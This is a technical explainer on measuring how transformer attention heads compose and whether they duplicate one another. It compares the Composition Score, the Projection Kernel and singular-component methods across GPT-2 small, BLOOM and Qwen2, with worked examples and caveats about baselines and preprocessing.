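| Query | 1 |
| Key | 4 |
| Value | 11 |

Only 16 of the 60 pairs remained, compared with 57 of 60 for the Projection Kernel. After preprocessing, many pairs appeared in both the query list and the key list, so the two scores became harder to tell apart.

This is strong evidence against comparing CS values from different preprocessing, but weaker evidence against CS itself. Folded weights are better in principle because they include a step that the signal passes through. They also remove the effect of an arbitrary split in scale between the learned factors and the weights. Doubling a learned factor and halving the matching column of W_Q, W_K and W_V in every head of the layer would change the unfolded score, but not the folded score or the model's attention. A list of top pairs from unfolded weights therefore partly reflects how training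 happened to set that split.

Researchers may switch between the original and preprocessed weights without noticing. TransformerLens, a widely used library for examining language models, applied this preprocessing by default in version 2.16.1 (June 2025). Version 3 (April 2026) introduced a new loader that keeps the original weights unless the user asks for the older behaviour, and version 4 (September 2026) removed the old loader. Updating a script to the new loader could therefore change which pairs it reports as the top pairs for the same model.

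Folding can't absorb the division by the standard deviation, and Elhage and colleagues warn that this makes paths through different sets of layers hard to compare. If the stream grows with depth, the same output makes up a smaller share of a distant head's input than of a nearby one's. CS doesn't account for distance, so equal scores for a pair of heads in layers 1 and 2 and a pair in layers 1 and 11 don't imply equal influence.

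### The error in the 2021 diagram

The original composition diagram by Elhage and colleagues contained an error in this norm. In a correction on the paper's page, co-author Chris Olah explains that the team had written a library to speed up calculations with matrices like these. For some quantities, such as the trace and the nonzero eigenvalues, AB and BA give the same result, so the library could use whichever product is the smaller matrix. It also did this for the Frobenius norm, where the shortcut isn't valid.

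For example, let A keep only the second coordinate of a vector, and let B move the second coordinate into the first and discard the rest. Applying A and then B gives BA = B, which has norm 1, but applying B and then A gives AB = 0. Both products have trace 0 and only zero eigenvalues, so comparing traces or eigenvalues would not catch the mistake. The formula with M, G and H is safe because it reorders P^T P inside a trace, whereas the library in effect reordered P itself.

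For key composition, the team meant to compute the norm of W_Q′^T W_K′ W_O W_V, but they computed the norm of either W_K′ W_O W_V W_Q′^T or W_V W_Q′^T W_K′ W_O. Both products contain W_V W_Q′^T, which compares what the earlier head's values read with what the later head's queries read. These match in an induction circuit. In "Aunt Sally … Aunt", for example, the previous-token head reads the first "Aunt" to copy it forward, and the induction head's query reads the second "Aunt". The faulty score therefore picked out induction circuits especially well and missed other kinds of composition.

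According to the correction, the error affected only one diagram, but the text drew conclusions from that diagram. Elhage and colleagues had written that the only significant composition in their two-layer model was through keys, from a single first-layer head. The corrected diagram still shows that connection as important, but it also shows others, mainly that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The claim that most heads take no part in substantial composition should be read with the same caution. So should the remark that most heads compose much less than random matrices would, because it describes the scores in the faulty diagram.

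The account of induction doesn't depend on the norm. The heads attended to the right places on repeated random tokens, and the eigenvalue test used a quantity for which the shortcut is valid. The conclusion that value composition matters little in this model has separate support. The team froze the attention patterns and measured the model's loss as they allowed longer chains of heads to contribute through values. Chains of two heads lowered the loss only slightly.

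### A procedure for using the score

1. **Fix the preprocessing.** Fold the layer-normalisation factors into W_Q, W_K and W_V, centre W_O, and state the library version and settings. Compute the full 768 × 768 product for a few pairs and check that the fast formula gives the same norm. As a second check, compute the scores on the original weights too, and treat any pair that ranks highly on only one version as doubtful.

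2. **Subtract the chance level.** The value 1/√d is enough for a first look. For a pair that matters, keep both heads' singular values, rotate one head's directions at random a few hundred times, and record the scores. Subtract their mean and report how many of them exceed the real score. Keep negative differences. Random rotations treat all directions of the stream alike, while real heads may crowd into some of them, so beating this baseline is only a minimum requirement.

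3. **Compare within layer pairs.** GPT-2 small has 66 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, with 144 head pairs in each. Ranking a score among those 144 holds the depth of both heads constant and removes much of the drift in norms and singular values. It also provides a second baseline, since a score can be well above 1/√d and still be typical for its two layers. Keep query, key and value scores in separate rankings.

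4. **Inspect the singular values.** Sort the terms p_i′ p_j (v_i′ · u_j)² and count how many it takes to reach 90% of CS². If one or two are enough, remove the largest singular direction from each head and recompute the score. Then run the model on text and measure how much the earlier head actually writes along the directions that remain important, and whether that amount varies between positions. If it is nearly the same at every source, a high key score says little about where the later head will attend.

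## Comparing subspaces instead of whole weight matrices

A high Composition Score can come from one or two heavily weighted directions. To avoid this, Yamagiwa and colleagues ignore the size of the weights and keep only their directions. They compare the subspace an earlier head writes to with the subspace a later head's queries, keys or values read from, using the Projection Kernel (PK).

### Principal angles and the Projection Kernel

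Principal angles measure how closely the directions of two subspaces match. If the subspaces, S and S′, each have m dimensions, there are m such angles, θ_1 to θ_m, and PK adds up their squared cosines:

PK(S, S′) = cos² θ_1 + … + cos² θ_m

It is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and m for identical ones, so two heads in GPT-2 small can score between 0 and 64. The calculation doesn't require a search for the angles:

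1. Take the earlier head's W_O and the transpose of the later head's W_Q, W_K or W_V. Both are 768 × 64.
2. Replace each matrix with an orthonormal basis for its columns, using a QR or singular value decomposition. Call the bases U and U′.
3. Compute the 64 × 64 matrix U^T U′ and add up its squared entries. The total is PK, and the singular values of this matrix are the cosines of the principal angles.

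For example, suppose one plane in three dimensions is spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and another by (3, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 1.73). An orthonormal basis for the second plane is (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.87). U^T U′ then has 1 and 0.5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the angles are 0 and 60 degrees and PK is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. If you skip step 2 for the second plane and use its original vectors, you get 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, which mostly reflects their lengths.

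PK is closely related to CS. If all of a head's singular values were equal, every squared cosine in the formula for CS² would have a weight of 1/4,096, and PK would equal 4,096 times CS². But PK uses only the later head's W_Q and the earlier head's W_O, while CS for queries also includes the later head's key weights and the earlier head's value weights.

This makes PK easier to apply to models with rotary encoding. The encoding rotates the query after W_Q produces it, so it doesn't change the directions W_Q reads from the residual stream. One PK value therefore covers every offset, whereas CS for queries or keys must be computed separately for each.

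### What counts as a high PK

For random subspaces, Yamagiwa and colleagues derive an approximately normal distribution with

mean = m²/d and variance = 2m²(d − m)² / (d²(d − 1)(d + 2))

For GPT-2 small, the mean is 5.33 and the standard deviation is about 0.11. They explain the mean with an analogy. If you put red balls in 64 of 768 boxes at random, and blue balls in 64 boxes chosen independently, you can expect 5.33 boxes to contain both colours.

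By this formula, a PK of 6 is six standard deviations above chance. But the subspaces of real heads aren't spread randomly over the residual stream. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared weights of the same type (query with query, key with key, and so on) across all pairs of heads and found an average PK of 7.65. That is more than 20 standard deviations above the random mean, so almost any pair could look significant.

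For this reason, they warn against using the formula for significance tests. Of the 16 ways to pair two heads' weights, comparing one head's value weights with another's output weights gives scores closest to the random distribution, but even these scores spread more widely than the formula predicts. That pairing could provide a more realistic baseline, because no signal passes from the directions an earlier head reads to the directions a later head writes. As with CS, ranking a pair against others from the same two layers is also safer than counting standard deviations.

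The 16 pairings provide a basic check on PK. Its distribution differs most from random for output weights paired with later queries, keys or values, for weights of the same type, and for queries paired with keys. One would expect a relationship in most of these pairings.

### How the rankings differ from those of CS

PK and CS largely agree over all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head in GPT-2 small. They agree much less among the pairs that rank in the top 3% on at least one metric.

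| Rank correlation between PK and CS | Queries | Keys | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.885 | 0.844 | 0.866 |
| Top 3% on either measure | −0.251 | −0.110 | 0.186 |

Yamagiwa and colleagues conclude that the measures behave differently for high scores, but much of the drop in correlation would occur anyway. Choosing pairs that score high on either measure excludes all the pairs that score low on both. For two normally distributed scores with an overall correlation of 0.87, this selection alone would reduce the correlation to about 0.2, which is enough to explain the result for values. The negative correlations for queries and keys suggest real disagreement between the measures, although the actual scores may not be normally distributed.

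The top-ranked pairs are more informative. For queries, PK's 20 highest scores include links from S-inhibition head 8.10 to name mover 9.6 and to backup name movers 10.1 and 10.6. These links fit the IOI circuit, but none of them is among the 30 highest CS scores. For keys, PK links previous-token heads such as 4.11 to induction heads. CS also finds such links, but fewer.

In a two-layer model with eight heads per layer, PK was high for the links from both top previous-token heads to the top induction head. CS was high for only one of these links and was fairly high for more unrelated pairs than PK was.

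### Does PK find the labelled heads?

Yamagiwa and colleagues also tested the rankings against 36 heads in GPT-2 small with known roles. They ranked all pairs by score and checked how many of the heads in the top pairs had labels. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of heads found so far that have a label, and recall is the share of the 36 labelled heads found so far. PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the average precision as recall rises from 0 to 1, and it equals 1 for a perfect ranking.

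They don't report a chance level, but it follows from the share of heads that are labelled. With 36 of 144 heads labelled, a random ranking has a precision of about 0.25 at every cutoff, and so a PR-AUC of about 0.25. With so few heads, random rankings would typically vary by about 0.03 around that value. The researchers ran the same test on BLOOM-560M, where 44 of 384 heads have labels, and on Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, where 41 of 336 do.

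| Measure | GPT-2, queries | GPT-2, keys | GPT-2, values | GPT-2 average | BLOOM average | Qwen2 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PK | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 | 0.268 | 0.251 |
| CS | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 | 0.141 | 0.190 |
| Simple-CS | 0.245 | 0.359 | 0.305 | 0.303 | 0.224 | 0.222 |
| Linear CKA | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.356 | 0.155 | 0.092 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.342 | 0.147 | 0.091 |
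| Chance | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

PK has the best average in all three models. In GPT-2 small, CS is clearly above chance only for keys, and its average of 0.265 is about what a random ranking would get. PK does well for queries and keys but only slightly better than chance for values. For values, Procrustes similarity does better than PK in GPT-2, as do linear CKA in BLOOM and CS in Qwen2.

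Simple-CS applies the CS formula directly to the two matrices that PK compares, for example W_O and the later head's W_Q. It keeps the emphasis on large weights but leaves out the other half of each head. Switching from CS to Simple-CS accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between CS and PK in BLOOM, about half in Qwen2, and 30% in GPT-2. A large part of PK's advantage therefore comes from leaving out the less relevant weights, not from ignoring weight size.

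However, Simple-CS can change even when what the head does stays the same, such as when we double some columns of W_O and halve the matching rows of W_V. This rescaling doesn't change PK or CS.

### What agreement with the labels can prove

The test has a problem, because Procrustes similarity and linear CKA succeed on values even though neither depends on whether two heads use the same directions. Procrustes similarity rotates one weight matrix in the residual stream to fit the other as closely as possible, then measures the remaining difference. Linear CKA compares the dot products among the columns of each matrix, which don't change under rotation.

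Suppose an earlier head writes to e1 and e2, and a later head reads from e3 and e4 with the same strengths. The later head can't read anything the earlier one writes, so PK and CS are both 0, but Procrustes similarity and linear CKA are both 1. When Procrustes similarity and linear CKA find labelled heads, it can't be because they detect communication.

The likely explanation is depth. Yamagiwa and colleagues report that the highest-scoring pairs on both measures are concentrated in late layers. In GPT-2 small, 10 of the 24 heads in the last two layers have labels, compared with 26 of the 120 heads in earlier layers, so a measure that ranked late heads first would score above chance. Depth may also raise PK's score. One could check by shuffling the labels within each layer many times and recomputing PR-AUC each time. The average would be a fairer chance level because the shuffling keeps the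 number of labels in each layer fixed. Depth is a less likely explanation for PK's results in the other two models, where PK scores at least twice the chance level while Procrustes similarity and linear CKA are close to chance or below it.

The test also counts heads rather than connections, so a high score between two backup name movers counts as two successes even if neither head reads the other's output. Counting connections doesn't solve this. Among the 60 highest-scoring pairs in GPT-2 small (20 each for queries, keys and values), both heads have labels in 18 pairs for PK, 3 for CS, 19 for Procrustes similarity and 22 for linear CKA. Chance would give about four. PK finds far more such pairs than CS, but the two measures that ignore shared directions find slightly more than PK.

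Twelve of the 36 labels come from attention scores on repeated random tokens rather than from the original IOI experiments, and some of those scores are modest. Head 2.5, for example, counts as a previous-token head with a score of 0.34. PK is also low between the outputs of duplicate-token or induction heads and the keys of S-inhibition heads, although the IOI study reported a relationship between them. The results show that heads in high-PK pairs are more likely to have a role in this circuit, but each connection still needs its own evidence.

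In a second test, Yamagiwa and colleagues asked whether heads in the same class have similar weights of the same type. The average PR-AUC was 0.047 for PK, 0.038 for Procrustes similarity and 0.013 for CS. Chance is about 0.0014, because so few of the 10,296 pairs belong to the same class. PK's lead comes mainly from the key weights of induction heads, where it scores 0.685 and CS scores 0.066. CS does better on the key weights of previous-token heads, with 0.111 against 0.010 for PK.

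The difference between PK and CS is much smaller in ROC-AUC, the probability that a random same-class pair ranks above a random other pair. In GPT-2, PK scores 0.809 and CS scores 0.785. In Qwen2, CS is slightly ahead, at 0.804 to 0.781. PK is better at placing some same-class pairs at the very top of the list, but not much better at ordering the whole list.

### When directions alone mislead

PK counts a barely used direction as much as a dominant one. Suppose an earlier head writes e1 with strength 10 and e2 with strength 0.001, and a later head reads e2 and e3. They share one direction, so PK is 1, even though the later head receives almost nothing from the earlier one. If the strength of 0.001 dropped to 0, the earlier head's subspace would lose a dimension and PK would fall to 0, but the head's output would hardly change.

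Small errors in the weights can also change which directions the subspace includes. If noise turns the weak output from (0, 0.001, 0) into (0, 0.001, 0.001), its direction rotates by 45 degrees. PK with a later head that reads e2 and e4 then drops from 1 to 0.5.

One can test for this by dropping directions with small singular values and recomputing PK. The singular values should come from the full OV or QK matrix, because those of W_O or W_Q alone depend on how training divided the scale between W_O and W_V, or between W_Q and W_K. If k directions remain in one head and l in the other, the chance level becomes kl/d. A high score deserves little trust if it disappears after one removes the directions whose singular values are below 1% of the largest.

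PK also depends on how the residual stream's coordinates are scaled, although rotating the whole stream doesn't change it. For example, if an earlier head writes (1, 1) and a later head reads only the first coordinate, using the weights (1, 0), the later head receives 1 and PK is 0.5. If we multiply the first coordinate of everything written to the stream by 10 and divide the matching reading weights by 10, the earlier head writes (10, 1), the later head uses (0.1, 0), and the result is still 1. But PK rises to 100/101, or about 0.99. Dividing the coordinate by 10 instead lowers PK to about 0.01.

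Yamagiwa and colleagues list this kind of dependence as a weakness of CS, but PK has the same weakness. In this example, CS is the square root of PK, so CS rises from 0.71 to 0.995 or falls to 0.10.

This concern matters in practice because layer normalisation's learned factors stretch the coordinates before each head reads them. In GPT-2 small, PK scores before and after folding in these factors and centring the output weights have an average correlation of 0.989 over the 16 pairings, while the correlation for CS falls to 0.546 for one pairing. The link from 8.10 to 10.6, which fits the IOI circuit, still drops out of PK's top 20 for queries.

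PK's stability here was found in only one model, and more uneven factors could change PK far more. It is better to compute PK on folded weights, because the scale of the coordinates is then no longer arbitrary. Stretching the stream would alter the division by its standard deviation, and therefore the model itself.

### Heads that share keys and values

Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads have separate queries but share one set of keys and values. In Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, each layer has 14 query heads but only two sets of key and value weights. Yamagiwa and colleagues handled this by giving each head a copy of the key and value weights it uses.

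Seven heads then have identical keys and values. An earlier head whose output matches those keys gets the same PK with all seven, so PK can't show which of them uses the signal. The copies also have the maximum PK of 64 with one another, regardless of the heads' roles. This inflates the results of the same-class test in Qwen2, since any two labelled heads that share keys and have the same role count as an easy success. Yamagiwa and colleagues left Qwen2 out of their analysis of highly connected heads because of these ties.

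For such models, one can treat each shared set of weights as a single node and report one key score and one value score for the whole group. Each head still has its own queries and outputs, so PK can compare those head by head. The researchers caution that their approach may not apply directly to multi-head latent attention, which many newer models use to compress keys and values.

### Head 4.7: a hub that needn't route much

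PK can also suggest that a head is a hub. Yamagiwa and colleagues define two scores for this. A head's inlet score is the sum of its PKs with the earlier heads that have a higher PK with it than with any other later head. Its outlet score is the sum of its PKs with the later heads that have a higher PK with it than with any other earlier head.

Head 4.7 of GPT-2 small (L4H7 in the paper's notation) has the highest inlet score for values, at 228, and the highest outlet score for keys, at 264. It also has the third-highest outlet scores for queries and values. These scores would fit a head that gathers information from many other heads and distributes it widely.

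However, 4.7 is also what the researchers call an identity head, one that tends to attend to its own position. On repeated random tokens, it gives its own position an average of 0.358 of its attention, compared with about 0.03 under uniform attention. This self-attention moves no content between positions and can only rewrite what is already at that position. The other 64% of its attention goes to other positions, so "identity head" describes only part of its behaviour on these sequences.

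Head 4.11, by contrast, puts 99% of its attention on the previous token, so it moves content almost everywhere it attends. Yet its outlet score for keys is 192, lower than that of 4.7. PK scores contain no information about attention, so changing either head's attention pattern would not affect its scores. Even a perfect identity head, which routes nothing, could be a hub by this measure.

BLOOM-560M also has identity heads with high hub scores. In head 6.3, each token attends to itself with an average weight of 0.64, and the head has the highest outlet score for keys, at 627. This suggests the pattern in GPT-2 small is not a coincidence, though its cause is unclear. These heads may relay information to later layers, or their weights may just align with directions that many heads use. Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that information also travels through the residual stream without passing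 through any head, so the scores alone don't measure how much later heads depend on 4.7.

One can measure how much such a head routes by running it on text and splitting its output at each position into the contribution from that position and the sum of the contributions from all other positions, which is the only part that is routing.

### Scoring one singular component at a time

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, take a middle course between ignoring weight size and letting it dominate. They first applied CS to whole matrices in GPT-2 small and found that heads known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random ones. They then split a head's OV matrix into its singular components:

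W_OV = σ_1 u_1 v_1^T + … + σ_64 u_64 v_64^T

Each component reads one direction, v_j, and writes one direction, u_j. If B is the later head's matrix, the score for one component is

c_j = ‖B(σ_j u_j v_j^T)‖ / (‖B‖ ‖σ_j u_j v_j^T‖) = ‖B u_j‖ / ‖B‖

The component's strength σ_j cancels out, so a weak component can score as high as a strong one. The later head's weights keep their magnitudes, so a match with a direction that head reads only weakly adds little to the score.

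The formula also shows how comparing whole matrices can hide a connection. CS² is the average of the squared component scores c_j², weighted by each component's share of the squared singular values. Suppose all 64 singular values are equal, one component scores 0.1, and the rest score 0.036, the chance level. That one component scores nearly three times chance, but CS for the whole head is only 0.038.

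PK can hide the same connection. If two heads share one direction exactly and are otherwise random, the expected PK rises only from 5.33 to 6.17, which is still below the average of 7.65 for weights of the same type.

Merullo and colleagues tested the method on the links from the four S-inhibition heads to name mover 9.9, and one component stood out in each S-inhibition head. In head 8.6 it was 8.6.2 (the third component, since they number from zero), which scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's components. In head 7.9 it was 7.9.6, only the seventh largest component, so CS could easily give it too little weight. Duplicate-token head 3.0 connected to the S-inhibition heads through their values, using two components.

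They then removed one component at a time by setting its singular value to zero. In the IOI task, they measured how much more attention head 9.9 paid to "Mary" than to the first "John". Removing the highest-scoring component generally reduced this difference by 7% to 14%, though removing the one in head 7.3 had little effect on its own. This connects the weight-based score to a change in a later head's attention. The reductions are modest, as expected when the other S-inhibition heads still carry the signal.

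The single direction also made the signal easier to interpret. The sign of an S-inhibition head's output along this direction depends on whether the model should avoid the first or the second name. The component therefore seems to carry the name's position in the sentence rather than the name itself.

Merullo and colleagues found one- and two-dimensional signals in connections through queries and values, but not through keys, where they examined the link from previous-token heads to induction heads. PK does detect such links, so the information may be spread over more than two directions.

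Singular components can also be unstable. If two singular values are nearly equal, a tiny change in the weights can mix their directions, and a signal carried by one component may then appear in both. Components with close singular values are safer to score as a group.

Merullo and colleagues started from interactions that earlier experiments had established. They also report recovering almost the full IOI circuit from the weights alone, but describe this as early evidence. A search for unknown connections involves many more comparisons. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads, which gives 608,256 component scores for queries alone. Some of these will be very high by chance, so a threshold that works for one known pair is too low for a search of the whole model.

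Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, use a similar decomposition but also look at which tokens activate the components. In their account, content passes between two tokens only if the tokens' vectors match a pair of QK directions and the source token's vector also has a large projection onto a direction the OV matrix reads. A component score alone doesn't show whether tokens in real text meet these conditions.

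## Judging whether two heads do the same job

Researchers look for duplicate heads to remove them, merge them or sort them into classes. Similar attention patterns are one sign of duplication, but two heads can attend to the same token and copy different things from it. Comparing the heads' weights also covers what they copy, but the result depends on which weights one compares.

### Raw query and key weights

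The simplest method is to write all the entries of a head's W_Q and W_K as one long vector and take the cosine between two heads' vectors. In GPT-2 small, each vector has 2 × 64 × 768 = 98,304 entries, so the cosine between two random heads is typically about 0.003 in magnitude.

The problem is that W_Q and W_K affect attention only through their product. If we flip the sign of every entry in both matrices, the QK matrix stays the same:

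(−W_Q)^T (−W_K) = W_Q^T W_K

Flipping the sign of the weights doesn't change where the head attends on any text, but the cosine between the original and flipped weights is −1, the score for exact opposites.

The sign flip belongs to a large family of changes. As *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) explains, one can multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix M if one multiplies W_K by the inverse transpose of M:

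(M W_Q)^T (M^−T W_K) = W_Q^T M^T M^−T W_K = W_Q^T W_K

Query and key biases must be transformed in the same way, as *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) shows. Similarly, replacing W_V with N W_V and W_O with W_O N^−1 leaves the OV matrix unchanged. In GPT-2 small, M and N each have 4,096 entries. In effect, each head has its own coordinates for queries and keys and another set for values, and nothing in training requires these to match between heads.

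Even simple rescaling can make raw cosine similarity misleading. Suppose two heads have identical key weights and unrelated query weights, and each weight matrix has norm 1. Their raw cosine is 0.5. If we divide both heads' W_Q by 10 and multiply both heads' W_K by 10, neither head's attention changes, but the cosine rises to 0.9999 because the key weights now dominate.

Rotary position encoding restricts which matrices M are allowed. It groups the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair at its own speed as the position changes, and M must commute with these rotations. *GaugeQuant* (2026) shows that if M is itself a rotation, it can only turn each pair by its own angle. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that M can also rescale each pair. For a 64-dimensional head, this leaves 32 angles and 32 scale factors instead of 4,096 free entries.

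That is still enough to make the raw cosine unreliable. Rotating every pair by the same angle θ gives weights whose cosine with the originals is cos θ, which is 0 at 90 degrees and −1 at 180 degrees, the sign flip again. The value and output weights keep their full freedom, since rotary encoding doesn't involve them.

Jin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Align Attention Heads Before Merging Them*, measured the effect of private coordinates in Llama 2 7B. They ran the model on 128 texts of 2,048 tokens and compared the value vectors, and separately the key vectors, that two heads in the same layer computed for the same token. For most pairs of heads, the vectors were nearly orthogonal. They then rotated one head's values to fit the other's as closely as possible, adjusting W_O to keep the model's output the same. Similarity rose sharply for values, and it also rose for keys, where only the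 pairwise rotations were available.

The low cosines were therefore partly due to the heads using different coordinates. But the higher cosines after rotation don't prove that the heads are duplicates, because the researchers chose each rotation to maximise similarity. If the value vectors within each head share a large constant component, one rotation can align the two heads' constants and raise the cosine for every token. Repeating the fit with one head's tokens shuffled would give a fairer baseline. Even if the values align, the two heads may write them to different directions of the residual stream.

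One way around the problem is to use only quantities that these changes can't affect. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) derives one such number, which measures how strongly a head can respond to rotary encoding. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, it predicted induction heads with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.74. But a single number can't identify duplicate heads, because very different heads may have the same value.

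### Why a study of shared heads found agreement anyway

Cao, Yang and Zhao (2024), in *Head-wise Shareable Attention for Large Language Models*, used the raw cosine to decide which heads could share one set of weights and so save memory. They report that the heads with the most similar query and key weights also had the most similar attention patterns. For Llama 2 7B, the lists of top pairs by each measure matched by 100%, 91.3% and 100% on three datasets.

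This is compatible with the sign flip. Nearly identical weights produce nearly identical QK matrices, and so similar attention when the inputs are similar. Different weights can produce the same QK matrix or different ones. A very high raw cosine between weights is therefore good evidence that two heads select sources in the same way, but a low one is hardly evidence that they select sources differently.

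The two lists still match more closely than this argument predicts. Heads that apply the same rule in different coordinates should appear in the attention list but not in the weight list, and there seem to have been few of them. Training may not choose the coordinates entirely at random. For instance, Llama 2 uses rotary encoding, so two heads that need the same speed of rotation have to use the same pair of coordinates.

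The lists may also have been very short. The 91.3% match could come from 21 pairs out of 23, while the model's 1,024 heads form more than 500,000 pairs, so the result may not extend beyond the most extreme cases. It's also unclear whether the study compared only weights, because its appendix describes averaging the weight similarity over ten Wikipedia samples, and weights don't vary with the text.

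Cao and colleagues then tested the matches by copying W_Q, W_K and W_V from the earlier head of each pair to the later one. Sharing 10% of the attention parameters this way lowered MMLU accuracy from 46.7% to 43.4%. Sharing 30% lowered it to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They emphasise that the model kept 99.5% of its performance on five reasoning tests, but the original model was already near chance on those. For example, it scored 33.0% on one with three answer options.

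The losses don't prove that the heads had different jobs either. The later head keeps its own W_O, which is fitted to values in that head's own coordinates. Suppose two heads have identical OV matrices, but one stores W_V and W_O and the other stores −W_V and −W_O. Copying W_V from the first to the second would flip the sign of the second head's output.

Another of their experiments fits this explanation. They matched the three matrices separately, so that a head could get its queries from one head and its keys from another. With 10% sharing in a different model, Baichuan2-7B, accuracy on the two-option test PIQA was 63.6%, compared with 75.3% when the matrices were kept together. Queries and keys from different heads don't necessarily use the same coordinates, so multiplying them may not produce useful matches. Separate matching may also have disturbed more heads. Jin and colleagues found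 that aligning the coordinates before merging heads significantly improved the merged model.

### Comparing OV matrices

The cosine between two heads' OV matrices avoids the problem because it compares the products W_O W_V, not the separate factors. It is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the two Frobenius norms. The sum equals the trace of (W_O^T W_O′)(W_V′ W_V^T), where each matrix in parentheses is only 64 × 64 in GPT-2 small. The same method works for QK matrices, but if the model uses rotary encoding, there is a separate result for each offset between positions.

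A cosine of −1 is meaningful here because it occurs when two heads write exactly opposite vectors for every input. This might happen if one head copies a name and the other suppresses it.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also compares what two heads read and write separately. It gives each head two symmetric matrices:

read matrix = W_OV^T W_OV, write matrix = W_OV W_OV^T

The cosine between two heads' read matrices is 1 if the heads read the same directions with the same relative strengths, and 0 if they share none. The cosine between their write matrices compares the directions they write in the same way. Suppose a head turns direction e1 into e3 and e2 into e4, both with strength 1. Here is how it compares with four others.

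| What the second head does | OV cosine | Read similarity | Write similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 → e3, e2 → e4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| e1 → −e3, e2 → −e4 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| e1 → e4, e2 → e3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| e1 → e5, e2 → e6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only the OV cosine shows whether the same input leads to the same output in both heads. The other two measures help explain a low OV cosine. In the third row, the heads use the same directions but connect them differently, while in the fourth they write to different places.

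All these cosines ignore overall size. Size usually matters little for OV matrices, but for QK matrices it can change the attention a lot. If one head's W_Q and W_K are exactly double another's, the two heads have a QK cosine of 1, but the first head's scores are four times as large and its attention is much sharper. The ratio of the norms is therefore worth reporting next to the cosine.

### Why the chance levels differ

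An OV cosine of 0.08 would be remarkable in GPT-2 small, but a write similarity of 0.08 would be ordinary. The difference comes from cancellation. Let one head have singular values σ_i, output directions u_i and input directions v_i, and mark the other head's with a prime. Before division by the norms, the two measures are sums of these terms:

- **OV cosine:** σ_i σ_j′ (u_i · u_j′)(v_i · v_j′)
- **Write similarity:** σ_i² σ_j′² (u_i · u_j′)²

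For unrelated heads, the terms of the OV cosine are as often negative as positive, so they average 0. The cosine's magnitude is typically about 1/768, or 0.0013. The terms of the write similarity are never negative, so they can't cancel, and each squared cosine averages 1/768. If both heads have 64 equal singular values, there are 64 × 64 terms, and normalizing divides their sum by 64. The chance level is therefore 64/768, or 0.083. Read similarity has the same chance level.

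Uneven singular values lower the chance level. In general, the 64 becomes the effective number of directions, (Σσ_i²)² / Σσ_i⁴, or the geometric mean of the two heads' effective numbers if they differ. When each head has a single dominant direction, both effective numbers are near 1 and the chance level is about 0.001.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* derives a baseline of d_head / (d + d_head + 1) for matrices with random entries, where d is the dimension of the stream and d_head is the head's internal dimension. The paper's model has d = 768 and d_head = 128, which gives a baseline of 0.1427. A simulation with 1,000 random pairs gave the same figure. The derivation treats each head as one random matrix, but an OV matrix is the product of two. Products of random matrices have more uneven singular values, which lowers the baseline to about 0.125. Computing the baseline from the real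 heads' singular values avoids the choice between these two random models.

### Do previous-token heads carry the same content?

Several heads in layer 1 of that model share a rule for attending to recent tokens, so the researchers compared the heads' OV matrices to see whether they also carry the same content.

They weighted the comparison by the data, because overlap along directions that real text never uses would be irrelevant:

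1. They collected the vectors that the layer reads, subtracted the mean, and found the principal axes, the directions along which the vectors vary most.
2. They expressed each OV matrix in terms of these axes and multiplied each axis by how much the data vary along it.
3. They built the read and write matrices from the result.

The weighted write matrix is, up to a constant factor, the covariance matrix of what the OV matrix writes for those tokens. Subtracting the mean also removes any output that is the same for every token.

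The weighting can itself let one direction dominate. Suppose two heads each read two directions with equal strength and share one of them. Their unweighted read similarity is 0.5. Weighting raises it to 0.9999 if the data vary ten times as much along the shared direction as along the others, and lowers it to 0.0001 if they vary a tenth as much. Even random heads would look alike if most of the variation lay along one axis. The baseline for weighted scores therefore comes from random matrices with the same weighting applied, and the figure of 0.1427 applies only to unweighted scores.

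They set aside head 1.4, which showed little previous-token behaviour, and compared the other five heads in the layer.

| Measure | Result compared with random matrices |
|---|---|
| Read similarity, weighted | About the same or slightly lower |
| Write similarity, weighted | About the same or slightly higher |
| OV cosine, unweighted | About the same, except for heads 1.1 and 1.2 |

The OV matrix of head 1.1, the main previous-token head, was more similar to head 1.2's than chance would predict, even though the two heads wrote to quite different subspaces. This can happen because the OV cosine's chance level is so low that a small overlap raises it well above chance. Suppose two 128-dimensional heads with equal singular values share two input directions, map them to the same two output directions, and are otherwise random. Their OV cosine is about 0.016, twelve times its typical chance size,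 but their write similarity rises only from a chance level of 0.167 to 0.178. Data weighting could make the shared directions even harder to detect if text rarely varies along them.

The researchers conclude that the results "weakly" suggest the heads carry different content from recent tokens, with very little redundancy. This may be because several heads together can read more of the residual stream than a single head can.

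Scores near chance rule out close duplicates, but they don't show that training divided the content between the heads, since unrelated heads would get the same scores. Scores well below chance would be better evidence of a division. The researchers report much lower read similarity between head 1.1 and some of the other heads, but this result comes from one layer of one small model.

A second behaviour, attention to punctuation and other boundaries in the text, showed a similar pattern. This time the comparison was weighted using only the 16% of tokens where the relevant key piece matters. The heads again read from fairly different subspaces, but wrote to somewhat more similar ones than random matrices would.

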